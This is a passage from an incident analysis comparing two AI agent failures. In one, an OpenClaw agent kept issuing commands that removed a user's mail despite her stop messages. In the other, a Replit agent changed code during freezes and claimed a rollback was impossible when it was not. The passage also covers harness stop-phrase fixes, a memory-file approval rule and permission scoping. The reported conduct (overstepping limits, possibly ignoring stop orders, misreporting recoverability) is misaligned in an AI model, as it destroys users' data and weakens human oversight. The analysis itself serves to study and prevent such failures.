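Y16 is dashed because Yue's OpenClaw version is unknown. If she had the old code, the harness would have treated her orders as ordinary chat messages and handled them according to a setting. In the current version, according to OpenClaw's *FAQ*, the harness passes such messages to the model during the run by default, but it can be set to hold them until the run is over.

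If Yue's harness passed the messages on, the model had three orders to stop in its context and still kept generating commands to remove mail, which would be a serious model failure. If the harness held them back, the model never received a stop order and couldn't have ignored one. The screenshot looks the same in both cases, so an investigator would need two charts until someone produced the exact model input for Y5.

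It is also unclear how much harm the failure of Yue's stop orders caused. Yue sent the first one at 6:01 pm, and the mail service's records could show how many e-mails had left the inbox by then. If only a few had, a working stop function would have prevented most of the loss. The records could also show how many messages the agent trashed and how many it only archived. Archived mail leaves the inbox but is not deleted, and mail services usually keep trashed mail for a while, so the permanent loss may have been much smaller than "wiped" suggests.

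### What changed after the inbox deletion

OpenClaw (2026) published version 2026.2.24 on 25 February, two days after Willison's entry. This version added about a dozen stop phrases in English and others in several more languages, and it began to accept stop phrases that end in punctuation. Three of the phrases match Yue's messages word for word, so her post probably prompted the change, although OpenClaw does not mention her in the release notes. An early form of the change included a test checking that "do not do that" would *not* stop a run, but the release reversed this.

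The new phrases only partly address Y16. The harness still requires the whole message to match one of them, so "Please stop deleting my e-mails" would presumably fail. A user in a hurry is quite likely to write something that isn't on the list.

The other reported change is a hard rule that the agent told Yue it had written into MEMORY.md, a file of lasting notes. The rule was to show a plan and get explicit approval before any bulk operation. Yue could check this by opening the file. Tom's Hardware says that text in MEMORY.md survives compaction, so the rule would address Y14 if it is there. The agent could still act against the rule, because it would only be text in the model's input.

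Neither change affects Y13, the best-supported causal factor on the chart. If the mail account had let the agent read and label messages but not remove them, the agent could not have emptied the inbox, even with a lost instruction and a failed stop order. Replit's separation of databases is the stronger kind of fix because it works whatever the model generates.

### The two incidents compared

| | Replit | OpenClaw |
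| --- | --- | --- |
| Repetition | Agent had changed code during earlier freezes | Agent issued several rounds of commands, one with a comment about looping until all old mail was gone |
| Correction | Rollback worked after the agent had said it was impossible | Yue ended the run by hand; agent said it had added a rule |
| Lost context | Possible, but no published evidence for or against it | Yue's own explanation, still unconfirmed |
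| Quality of evidence | 11 solid boxes, 3 dashed; company confirmed the deletion | 11 solid boxes, 6 dashed; screenshot has commands and timed messages |

The OpenClaw chart has twice as many dashed boxes, but I would not take that as a sign of weaker evidence.

Public material on the inbox deletion was detailed enough to suggest specific explanations, each of which a single log or settings file could confirm or rule out. For the Replit deletion, too little is public about the minutes before the command to justify even a dashed box in that part of the chart.
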